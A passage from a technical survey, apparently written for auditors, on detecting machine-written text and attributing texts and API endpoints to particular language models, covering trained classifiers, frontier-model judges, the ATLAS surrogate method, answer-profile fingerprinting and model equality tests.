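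For the current generation, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These are the company's own results, and they can't all come from the same test, because a detector with those two error rates has an AUROC of at least 0.9965.

An outside check supports the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two. The same study found that Pangram 4 caught only 71% of non-English machine texts. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for Pangram 4.1 also excludes machine translations from the detector's scope. Auditors of multilingual services can therefore expect many more misses than the headline figures suggest.

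### Classifiers and models they have not seen

A trained classifier can fail when a new model appears. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had models rewrite research paper abstracts and ran the results through the classifier Pangram 3.3.2. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models, but soon after GPT-5.4's release it labelled only 34% of that model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted.

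This seems to contradict MAABench, where detectors trained on GPT-5 and its contemporaries missed few texts from later versions, including GPT-5.4. OTBDetector, the weakest of the three trained detectors in the table, missed 0.43% of the later versions' texts. Even if GPT-5.4 wrote all the missed texts, OTBDetector caught at least 93% of that model's output.

Ren and colleagues asked for rewrites, while Ko and colleagues asked for new texts. Rewriting alone can't explain the failure, because Pangram recognized older models' rewrites. Pangram's threshold may matter more. The company aims for almost no false positives on any kind of writing, while the MAABench detectors were allowed a 1% false positive rate on a narrow range of genres. If GPT-5.4's abstracts are somewhat closer to human writing, a strict threshold would miss many more of them. Neither study tests this explanation, and Pangram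 has since released newer versions.

Deliberate rewriting had an even larger effect. When Ren and colleagues rewrote texts to evade Pangram, its detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They propose a detector that retrains on the unlabelled texts it has to judge, using known human texts for comparison. If many of the unlabelled texts come from the same model, their shared patterns stand out. The detector caught 93% of the disguised texts. It suits an auditor with thousands of reviews or social media posts, but not one with a single essay.

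Human writing changes as well. Ren and colleagues took another supervised method, which estimates the share of machine text in a collection, and trained it on abstracts from 2010. It then attributed 15% of sentences in 2020 abstracts to language models, when the true share was close to zero. The human examples are hard to update now that recent text may itself come from a model.

### Asking a frontier model who wrote the text

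Early chat models did badly as detectors, but newer ones are much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested 72 models released since July 2024 on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. Models' general capability had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy on prose and ideas together.

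The judge receives one text and a fixed prompt, without examples, web access or other tools. It has to list observations with quotations, give an explanation, and then estimate from 0 to 1 how much of the prose a model produced. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The judge also has to assess whether the ideas came from a person, a model or both.

Ten models completed the full test of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. In 16,149 of these documents, a model supplied both the ideas and the prose. The next table compares the main judges with two trained detectors on these texts. The false positive rates come from 9,687 English texts written by humans.

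| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| ProseLens | 93.9% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 both catch about 97% of AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one human text (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none, but with so few errors, the true false-positive rates could be as high as 0.05% for Carbon and 0.03% for Pangram. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents from these figures, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation. On all 11,689 human documents, Carbon flagged about 35 (0.3%), nearly all of them among the excluded documents. Those flags are correct if the documents were machine-translated, but otherwise Carbon is much less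 reliable outside English than the 0.01% implies.

Because the datasets are public, the judges may have seen some of the texts during training. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories that postdate the detectors' training cutoffs, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model tested. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human. Who wrote those articles is uncertain, so the news test measures agreement between detectors more than accuracy.

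One co-author, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs and co-wrote its 2024 report. Another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and both companies supported the project with credits or in other ways. These ties are a reason to replicate the results, although a finding that general-purpose models match Pangram does little to help Pangram's business. According to the paper, processing 1,000 documents at standard prices costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. The paper also cites a September 2026 test by Vals AI, an evaluation company, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

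### Light editing

Accuracy falls when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes, rewrites or polishes the prose. Carbon identified the prose as AI-written in 81% of these texts, Opus 5.5 in 82%, Sol in 83% and ProseLens in only 46%. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram here because it labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, while any text that has passed through a model counts as AI-assisted in their datasets.

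That definition accounts for part of the difficulty. In one of the datasets, OpAI-Bench, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, and a judge could reasonably call such a text human. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), which introduced the dataset, tracked a Claude Haiku model's F1 score for AI writing as the edits accumulated. Depending on the genre, F1 was between 7% and 26% at the first stage of editing and between 40% and 83% at the last. F1 tends to rise simply because there is more AI writing to find, so the increase overstates how much better the judge became.

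The judges' reasoning can mislead them too. About a tenth of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument for a human text that a model had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. However, changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered very few of its verdicts, so the date may often justify a judgment that has other causes. An auditor shouldn't treat a judge's explanation as proof of how it reached its answer.

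### A judge the auditor does not control

A frontier judge solves one access problem but makes the auditor depend on the judge's provider. The auditor can't inspect Gemini 4 Carbon's weights or keep a copy, and Google can update or withdraw the model during an investigation. The judge may also refuse to answer. Desai and colleagues dropped 454 documents because at least one of the ten models gave no usable reply. The auditor must also send possibly confidential text to the provider, which could be the company under audit. Pangram is also a paid service, so it has most of the same drawbacks.

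A surrogate on the auditor's own computer has none of these problems, and anyone with the same weights can reproduce its scores years later. Open-weight judges offer the same control but are weaker detectors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15% of human texts by default. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 62% of all texts with AI prose, including the rewritten ones, compared with 95% for Carbon.

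ProseLens may be a better choice for an auditor who needs both accuracy and control. It is an open trained classifier that she can run herself, and it caught 93.9% of fully AI-generated texts while flagging about three of the 9,687 human ones. ProseLens may have had some advantage in this test, because one of its developers co-authored Desai and colleagues' paper and three of the 24 datasets come from the project that produced ProseLens. Desai and colleagues didn't run Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT, so there is no comparison on the same documents. But Binoculars caught only 26% of machine texts on MAABench, at a much higher false positive rate. The need for control is no longer a good reason to rely on an off-the-shelf surrogate's likelihoods alone to detect unedited English text.

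## Experiments on naming the model that wrote a text

Investigators who want to trace a harmful text to a provider, or to check whether a company trained its model on a rival's outputs, need to know which model or model family wrote the text. Fitted surrogates and frontier judges can now identify some sources with few errors. The surrogates misattribute text from new model versions, and both methods misattribute text from models that write like a competitor's.

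### Why attribution is harder than detection

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution as a choice among many classes. A provider can make the choice easy by planting a marker, such as a watermark, in everything its model writes. Outside auditors can't do that, so they have to look for the candidate model i with the highest P(text | model i). Pang and colleagues stress that the answer is always probabilistic. The rule also assumes that every candidate is equally likely before the text is read, which matters a great deal when two candidates write alike.

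Attribution also depends on small differences between models. Habits that all models share are enough for detection but don't help identify the model, as in the earlier example of two models that a single surrogate couldn't tell apart.

Each additional candidate also adds a chance of error. If a method ranks any given rival above the true source for 1% of texts, it will misattribute at most 4% of texts when there are four rivals, but could misattribute as many as 33% when there are 33. The set of candidates also keeps changing. A developer may release several versions of a model in a year, each with a somewhat different writing style, and may train some of them on text from another developer's model.

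### How ATLAS compares families

ATLAS, the method of Ko and colleagues, builds all its fitted surrogates on one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with fixed weights, which reduces the computing resources they need.

For each family k, ATLAS learns a small adapter. Wherever the adapter acts, it replaces a matrix of weights W with

W_k = W + B_k · A

where A and B_k are much smaller matrices. All the families share A, and each has its own B_k. Each family also has a learned vector that the model reads before the text, rather like a label. The additions for all five families come to about 25 million numbers, or 0.33% of the model.

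Training on a text by Claude adjusts only Claude's adapter and the shared matrix, to make that text more probable. The training objective does not reward ATLAS for telling Claude from GPT. Ko and colleagues chose this approach because a classifier trained to separate the families can rely on any cue that separates the training texts, including cues that disappear when the topic or model version changes.

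To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through all five adapted models and records ℓ(k,t), the log probability that family k's model gives to token t. It could simply add these up and choose the family with the highest total. Instead, it gives each family a score between 0 and 1 at every token:

r(k,t) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ max(0, ℓ(j,t) − ℓ(k,t)))

The sum runs over the other families j. A family scores 1 on a token if no other family gave that token a higher probability, and less than 1 otherwise. The temperature T softens the penalty. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over temperatures of 1, 2, 4 and 8, then attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

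Take an invented text of four tokens and two candidate families:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under family 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.001 | Product 0.000064 |
| Probability under family 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Product 0.0004 |
| Family 1's score at T = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | Average 0.76 |
| Family 2's score at T = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Average 0.63 |

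The text's total likelihood is about six times as high under family 2 as under family 1, entirely because of the last token. Clipping limits how much one token can affect the score, so ATLAS attributes the text to family 1. Averaging over all four temperatures narrows the gap to 0.82 against 0.81 but doesn't change the attribution.

The adapted models only approximate their sources, and they are probably least accurate for rare tokens, where a small error in probability is a large error in its logarithm. Clipping limits the effect of these errors, though it would discard good evidence if the adapted models matched their sources exactly. The results fit this explanation. With 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on later model versions from 78.2% to 82.8% but made almost no difference on the versions used in training.

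### Accuracy on new genres and later versions

All five families in MAABench answer the same prompts, so a method can't identify a text's source from its topic. Ko and colleagues tested attribution under the same three conditions as detection, and under a fourth in which only the genre and system prompt were new. The later versions are three subsequent releases from each family. Testing a method on versions newer than those used to build it is called version shift. The table shows accuracy, which would be 20% by guessing.

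| Method | Genres and versions as in training | New genres | Later versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT score | 44.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Binoculars score | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Sniffer (four published models) | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Idiosyncrasies (trained classifier) | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ATLAS (fitted surrogates) | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

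Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each reduce a text to one number, and the numbers for the five families overlap heavily. Ko and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to convert each number into a choice of family, so an auditor with only a downloaded model couldn't have obtained even these modest results.

Sniffer compares the likelihoods of each word under four published models, and a small neural network learns to identify the source from the pattern. Its 76% accuracy shows that several unmodified surrogates together can provide information about authorship. Much of that information is lost when the genre and version change, and accuracy falls below 50%.

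ATLAS's accuracy fell by less than two points on new genres but by 15 on later model versions. Trained detectors could still identify text from those versions as machine-written with little difficulty. A new release evidently still writes like a language model, but less like its predecessor. ATLAS's accuracy fell further with each successive release, and on the newest GPT version it no longer outperformed an ordinary trained classifier.

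ATLAS mistakes Gemini's and GPT's texts for Claude's more often than the reverse. On later versions, it attributes 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude. When the genre is also new, these shares rise to 52.5% and 24.2%, while Claude's own texts are still attributed correctly more than 92% of the time. If all five families were equally common, at most 57% of the texts that ATLAS assigned to Claude in this last condition would be Claude's, well below its overall accuracy of 74%.

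More training text improves ATLAS's accuracy on later model versions only slightly. With 1,000 texts per family, it scored 80.1% on these versions, and thirty times as many texts raised this to 84.4%. Because so few texts are needed, auditors with text-only access could sample each new release as it appears and refit the adapters. Ko and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, but the accuracy of 99.7% on versions in the training data suggests that it would help.

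The choice of base model also matters little, unlike in off-the-shelf detection. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the open model OLMo-2-7B or with Qwen3-8B changed accuracy by about three points at most. Even a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 78.3% on later versions, although it did considerably worse on new genres. Once the surrogate has learned from each source, its original resemblance to any of them seems unimportant.

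Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, a set of texts from seven small open models, where random guessing would be right 14% of the time. After training on news, ATLAS attributed essays with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best rival method. Its accuracy fell to 41.9% when the models had revised or continued text written by a person, and no other method did better. This is a serious limit for auditors, who will often encounter text written partly by a person and partly by a model.

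MAABench's five families come from five different developers. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) points out that most attribution tests use a fixed list of candidates and report a single accuracy figure, so they show little about how accuracy changes as the candidates become more alike. MAABench improves on this by testing later versions, but it doesn't test whether ATLAS can tell one Claude version from another.

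### Attribution by retrieval

kNNProxy, which corrects a surrogate with stored examples of a model's writing, can name a source without any training. Wong and colleagues built one store for each of four models and computed the likelihood of every test text with each store in turn. The store that gave the highest likelihood determined the answer.

Average accuracy was 84%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method correctly identified 94% of Llama 2's texts and 88% of PaLM 2's, so it must have averaged about 77% on the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant. It mostly mistook Claude Instant for Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

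This result can't be compared directly with ATLAS's 99.7%. The texts came from DetectRL, whose paraphrased and altered writing should make attribution harder. But the stores came from the same benchmark and there were only four candidate models, which should make it easier. Developers have long since replaced all four models, and Wong and colleagues didn't test the stores on later versions. Adding a model would only require a new store.

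### Frontier models as judges, with no list of candidates

ATLAS and kNNProxy can identify only sources that an auditor has already sampled. Desai and colleagues, whose tests of human and machine authorship appear in the previous section, also asked five frontier models to name the developer, family and version behind a text, without giving them a list of candidates. These models aren't surrogates, because they don't compute likelihoods for the text, but their task is the one an auditor would face with a text of unknown origin.

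The texts came from 34 models by 11 labs, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model received the same prompts for 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. Most were far longer than those in MAABench. The median story was about 2,000 words long, and the median news article was nearly 900.

| Judge | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab: other eight | Right lab: all texts | Right exact model |
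|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon almost always identify text from the three largest labs, even when it comes from models too new to have been in their training data. Opus 5.5 named OpenAI for 94.7% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a week after it. Version shift evidently hurts these judges much less than it hurts ATLAS, although nobody has run ATLAS and the frontier judges on the same texts. The difference may be partly because the judges had seen text from many versions of each family, whereas ATLAS had seen only one. Longer texts may also have helped, although Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right lab for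 all 29 of the three labs' texts that were under 500 words.

The result holds in other languages. On opinion pieces in seven languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Russian, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of the texts from the three largest labs and 15.8% of those from other labs.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Usually it named an older model from the same lab. A judge can hardly name a version it has no information about, so this failure will persist as long as labs release models faster than judges are updated with information about them. An auditor who needs the version has to sample text from the candidate models, or send chosen questions to an endpoint if she has access to one.

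The judges' explanations agree on what distinguishes each lab. According to the judges, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and stock phrases, and invents sources and quotations in its news articles. An editor could remove some of these signs in minutes, especially the punctuation. The test used only unedited text, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on these signs.

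Another reason for the high accuracy on the three largest labs is that the judges name them often. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic, 39% when it named OpenAI, and 79% when it named one of the eight smaller labs. These shares depend on the mix of texts, more than half of which came from the eight smaller labs. GPT-6.1 Sol is an extreme case. It named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of all texts, so its 58.8% is much less impressive than it looks.

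### What a "Claude" verdict is worth

Many of the wrong "Anthropic" answers were about texts written by open-weight models from Chinese labs. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

Suppose an auditor has narrowed the source of a text to Claude or Kimi K3 and considers them equally likely. Opus 5.5 names Anthropic for 95.7% of Claude's texts and, to give it the benefit of the doubt, for 89% of Kimi K3's. If it attributes her text to Claude, Bayes' rule gives

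P(Claude | verdict) = (0.5 × 0.957) / (0.5 × 0.957 + 0.5 × 0.89) = 0.52

The verdict raises her probability that Claude wrote the text from 50% to 52%. If GLM-5.3 were a third equally likely candidate, that probability would be 35% after the verdict. If she already had good reason to think Claude was nine times as likely as Kimi K3, the verdict would raise it from 90% to 91%, and nearly all of her confidence would come from the earlier reason.

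The same "Claude" verdict is strong evidence when the alternative is GPT. Opus 5.5 named the wrong lab for only 2.3% of OpenAI's texts, so the verdict would raise the probability of Claude from 50% to at least 98%. Any estimate of the judge's reliability therefore has to specify which other models could have written the text.

An auditor could collect more texts from the same account, but at the rates above she would need about a hundred to reach average odds of 20 to 1 that the source was Claude and not Kimi K3, assuming the judge's errors are independent. She would need many more if Kimi K3's true rate were closer to Claude's. Sampling both models and training a classifier to tell them apart would probably work better, but Desai and colleagues didn't try this.

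### Why Kimi K3 reads like Claude

One possible reason is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A student model can pick up its teacher's style along with its abilities. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic has accused Moonshot of running a campaign to extract Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, and Zhipu of running one for 17 days in June and July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. US agencies also report in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

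The history of the Kimi family fits this account. Fable 5.2 named Moonshot for 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts, 77% of Kimi K2.6's and none of Kimi K3's. Alibaba's Qwen models changed similarly, except that the newest ones read like GPT. Fable 5.2 named Alibaba for at least 80% of the texts by each of three earlier Qwen releases, but for almost none by the Qwen3.8 models. All three of the better judges also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

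A judge may name Claude only because it can't identify the model and defaults to a familiar lab. Desai and colleagues believe this explains most of the texts by open-weight models that the judges attributed to Claude, because the explanations for those texts mention few of Claude's distinctive habits. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed about 90% of the texts by Kimi K2, a 2025 model, to Claude, but found far fewer of Claude's habits in those texts than in Kimi K3's. The judges' explanations for texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did mention such habits, including dry wit and spaced dashes.

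Those explanations come from the judges that made the attributions, and a judge that has already chosen Claude may cite features that fit that choice. Desai and colleagues therefore also compared the models with Burrows' Delta, an old statistical measure of style. It counts how often each writer uses the 150 most common words, and the researchers added 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. It then converts the counts to a common scale and averages the differences between two writers. The measure showed the same shifts in the newest releases. These shifts remained after the researchers removed the effects of an information-dense style that recent models from several labs share.

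This makes it likely that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do write like Claude and that the judges aren't merely guessing. It doesn't explain how the two models came to write that way.

### Recovering a known teacher

Attribution methods could help auditors if they can identify which model another model was distilled from. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS only on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts from six open models whose publishers state which model each was distilled from.

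Each family's score for a text was the average log probability under that family's adapter minus the average under plain Qwen2.5-7B. The scores were then rescaled using texts by Mistral and Llama models, so that an adapter that gives higher probability to all machine text would gain no advantage. The family with the highest rescaled score was named as the text's source. The experiments also measured how often plain Qwen gave a text a higher average log probability than any of the three adapters did, which would suggest that none of the families was a good match.

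| Student's base model | Stated teacher | Texts assigned to teacher's family | Texts that plain Qwen explained best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus, version unstated | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 1.5% |

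ATLAS assigned most texts from each student to the right family, so it identified all six teachers. Guessing would get all six right once in 729 attempts on average. Two of the students were built on Qwen3-8B and started from the same weights, but ATLAS still matched each to its own teacher, so it must have detected something the students learned in distillation.

Six successes are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a method that is right only 61% of the time. The test was favourable to ATLAS because at least four of the six teachers were the exact versions on which Ko and colleagues had trained the adapters, and the publishers had openly distilled each student from a single named teacher. A lab that wanted to hide its source could mix several teachers or rewrite their outputs before training on them. Kimi K3's alleged teacher, Claude Fable 5, is also a later model than any in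 ATLAS's training data, and the method is weakest on later versions.

Ko and colleagues then ran the same procedure on commercial and open-weight models with no stated teacher. ATLAS assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's to Claude. It assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92.2% of Grok 4.7's to GPT. Ko and colleagues present these results as resemblances and don't assume that distillation took place.

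ATLAS must choose among Claude, GPT and Gemini even when none of them was the teacher, so its choice can mislead. It places Kimi K2.6 closest to Claude, but Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, correctly identified Moonshot in 77% of Kimi's texts. A model can resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own.

The comparison with plain Qwen is meant to catch models that match none of the three families, and it did so for two older, small models, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B. Plain Qwen was the best explanation for 68% and 75% of their texts, but for at most 0.4% of the texts from Grok 4.7 and each of the seven recent models in the main comparison. These recent models may all have learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini, or the adapters may explain almost any modern chat model better than plain Qwen does, because plain Qwen has had no chat training.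 Testing this would require recent models known to have had no contact with the three families' outputs, which may be hard to find. The comparison also can't yet serve as an open-set test, since it would accept new models that ATLAS has never sampled.

Style can also spread without anyone querying a rival's API. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A lab that trains on recent web pages will absorb some of Claude's and GPT's writing, even unintentionally. It might also learn from an open model that had learned from Claude. Resemblance also doesn't show who copied whom, although release dates sometimes settle that. Account records would show whether a lab had collected a rival's outputs on a large scale, but the rival holds those records and has an interest in the answer.

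## Identifying the model behind an API, in tests and on live services

Identifying the model behind an API is easier than tracing a found text to its source, because the auditor can choose the prompts. Most identification methods use reference profiles instead of surrogate models.

### Why choosing the questions helps

If a known copy of the model answers "Name a smell" with "petrichor" in 45 of 60 tries, the auditor can estimate that the model gives this answer 75% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Using a surrogate from another developer would only add error, since it may name a different smell most often.

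A question is useful for identifying a model if that model answers it consistently and other models answer it differently. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that a request for a romantic poem gets a different reply each time even from one model, while an easy factual question gets the same reply from nearly every model. They write questions to suit the service under test, such as medical questions for a medical assistant, and compare its replies with those of 27 candidate models. Their method identified the right model 80.6% of the time when the services used 18 different system prompts.

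They also tried likelihood scoring in a small pilot. Four open models answered questions about software, and each then scored all the replies, generally giving its own the highest likelihood. Because the candidate models did the scoring, an auditor using this method would need the weights of every candidate.

A model's replies reveal less about it than its weights do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, cite benchmark results in which comparing weights was nearly perfect and comparing replies was much less reliable. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a question with synonyms and measures how much the reply changes. They prove that, for a single simplified unit of a neural network, this rate of change carries more information about that unit's weight than one output does. But an outside auditor has to estimate the rate from several outputs, and the estimate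 can't contain more information than those outputs combined.

### Scoring one-word answers

Parikh compares an endpoint's one-word answers with the answers he recorded from each known model. A model's score is the sum, over all questions c and the endpoint's answers a, of

log [(n(c,a) + 0.1) / (N(c) + 0.1 · V(c))]

Here n(c,a) is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, N(c) is the number of answers recorded for the question, and V(c) is one more than the number of different answers from all models. Adding 0.1 gives answers missing from the profile a probability above zero, so that a single missing word can't rule out a model.

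Take two invented models with eight recorded answers to each question, and suppose V(c) is 10, so the denominator is always 9.

| Endpoint's answer | Times in model 1's profile | Times in model 2's profile | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell: petrichor | 6 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.011 | +4.11 |
| Bird: sparrow | 4 | 7 | 0.456 | 0.789 | −0.55 |
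| Tool: hammer | 8 | 8 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | +3.56 |

Model 1 is about 35 times as likely as model 2 to give these three answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from "petrichor", while "hammer" adds none because both models always output it.

Simpler rules lose some of this evidence. On the 66 questions that every model answered eight times, Parikh's score identified the exact model from forty answers 92% of the time. Counting matches with each model's most frequent answers identified it 76% of the time, because that rule ignores the occasional unusual answers that distinguish models best. Measuring the distance between answer distributions identified it 65% of the time, because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution.

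On the full set of questions, accuracy among the 94 models rose from 54.5% with ten answers to 92.5% with forty and 98.4% with all 96. Parikh tested on answers left out of the profiles but collected in the same runs. When 14 of the models answered 31 questions twice on a later day, he still identified them 98% of the time.

Hidden instructions make the task harder. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 89% when Parikh told the 14 models to be helpful assistants, and to 86% when he gave them a persona named Ava. The loss ranged from 6 to 16 points, depending on the prompt and the number of answers. Asking each of the 31 questions four times raised accuracy to 94% with the first prompt and 91% with the second.

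Parikh built the profiles through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, companies that run models and sell access to them. To test the profiles elsewhere, he queried ten open models directly through DeepInfra, one of those hosts, under random code names and recorded his guesses before he looked at the key. All ten guesses were right when he used all the questions, and eight were right when he used only the best twenty. Ten correct guesses out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. Because DeepInfra handles some of OpenRouter's requests, a few of its answers may already have been in the profiles.

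### Checking a claimed identity

Bruckner asks each model for a random number, a favourite colour, a coin flip and seven similar things in four languages, usually 30 times each. He measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' answers, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. His equal error rate for this comparison was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one.

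The 7.3% is too optimistic for most audits. It comes from comparing two halves of one model's answers, which share the same mix of hosts, whereas an auditor usually compares a suspicious endpoint with a reference copy on another host. For the same model on different hosts, the median divergence was 0.227, and AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.880 would correspond to an equal error rate of about 20%. However, some of those hosts may have altered the model, in which case a rejection would be correct.

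Bruckner also used the profiles to identify a model's family, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The task was harder than Parikh's, where accuracy was 92.5%. Bruckner removed the model's own profile and looked for the most similar one among the rest, which simulates an auditor facing a new release she has never sampled. Further training can also hide a model's origins. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

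Both researchers found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, answers very much like the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. Bruckner measured a divergence of 0.141 between them, about the same as between two halves of a single model's answers. This is good evidence that the two endpoints behave alike on the kinds of questions tested, but it doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen3 235B.

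### Testing whether two endpoints give the same replies

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted copy doesn't need profiles of other models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and compare the replies character by character. The similarity of two replies depends on how many positions have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then

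D = (average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) − 2 · (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose that on one prompt the reference returns "dawn" 80% of the time and "noon" 20%, while the endpoint returns each word 50% of the time. The two words match in one of four letter positions, so their similarity is 0.25, and identical words have a similarity of 1. The average similarity is 0.76 between two reference replies, 0.625 between two endpoint replies, and 0.625 between a reference reply and an endpoint reply. D is therefore 0.76 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.625 = 0.135. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

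Samples from a single model also differ by chance. To allow for this, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance D each time. She concludes that the sources differ if the original D is larger than 95% of the values from the shuffled sets.

Gao and colleagues tried this on altered copies of open models, some quantized and others watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median power, or chance of catching an alteration, was 77.4%. Detecting a completely different model was easier. The test caught every such swap except those between some pairs of Llama models, which it caught only about three-quarters of the time.

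The rank-based uniformity test also uses the reference model's probabilities. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor collects one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from her own copy of the reference model. She scores each reply by how highly her copy ranks its tokens. If the endpoint runs the same model, the endpoint reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100. If it falls near the bottom on many prompts, the endpoint is probably running something else. The calculation resembles surrogate scoring, but it requires the weights of the model the provider claims to serve.

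*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more pessimistic about equality tests. In its experiments with quantized copies of smaller models, the test's power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unaltered model. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the models, so an equality test can flag harmless changes.

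### What token counts reveal

APIs usually report how many tokens were in each prompt, because customers pay by the token. Models with different tokenizers divide text differently, so these counts might identify the model at almost no cost. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the counts reveal a model's family.

Suppose one endpoint reports 12, 20, 31 and 8 tokens for four texts, and another reports 15, 23, 34 and 12. The differences are 3, 3, 3 and 4. Chen's score is the share of texts with the most common difference, here 0.75. A hidden system prompt doesn't lower the score, because it adds the same number of tokens to every message.

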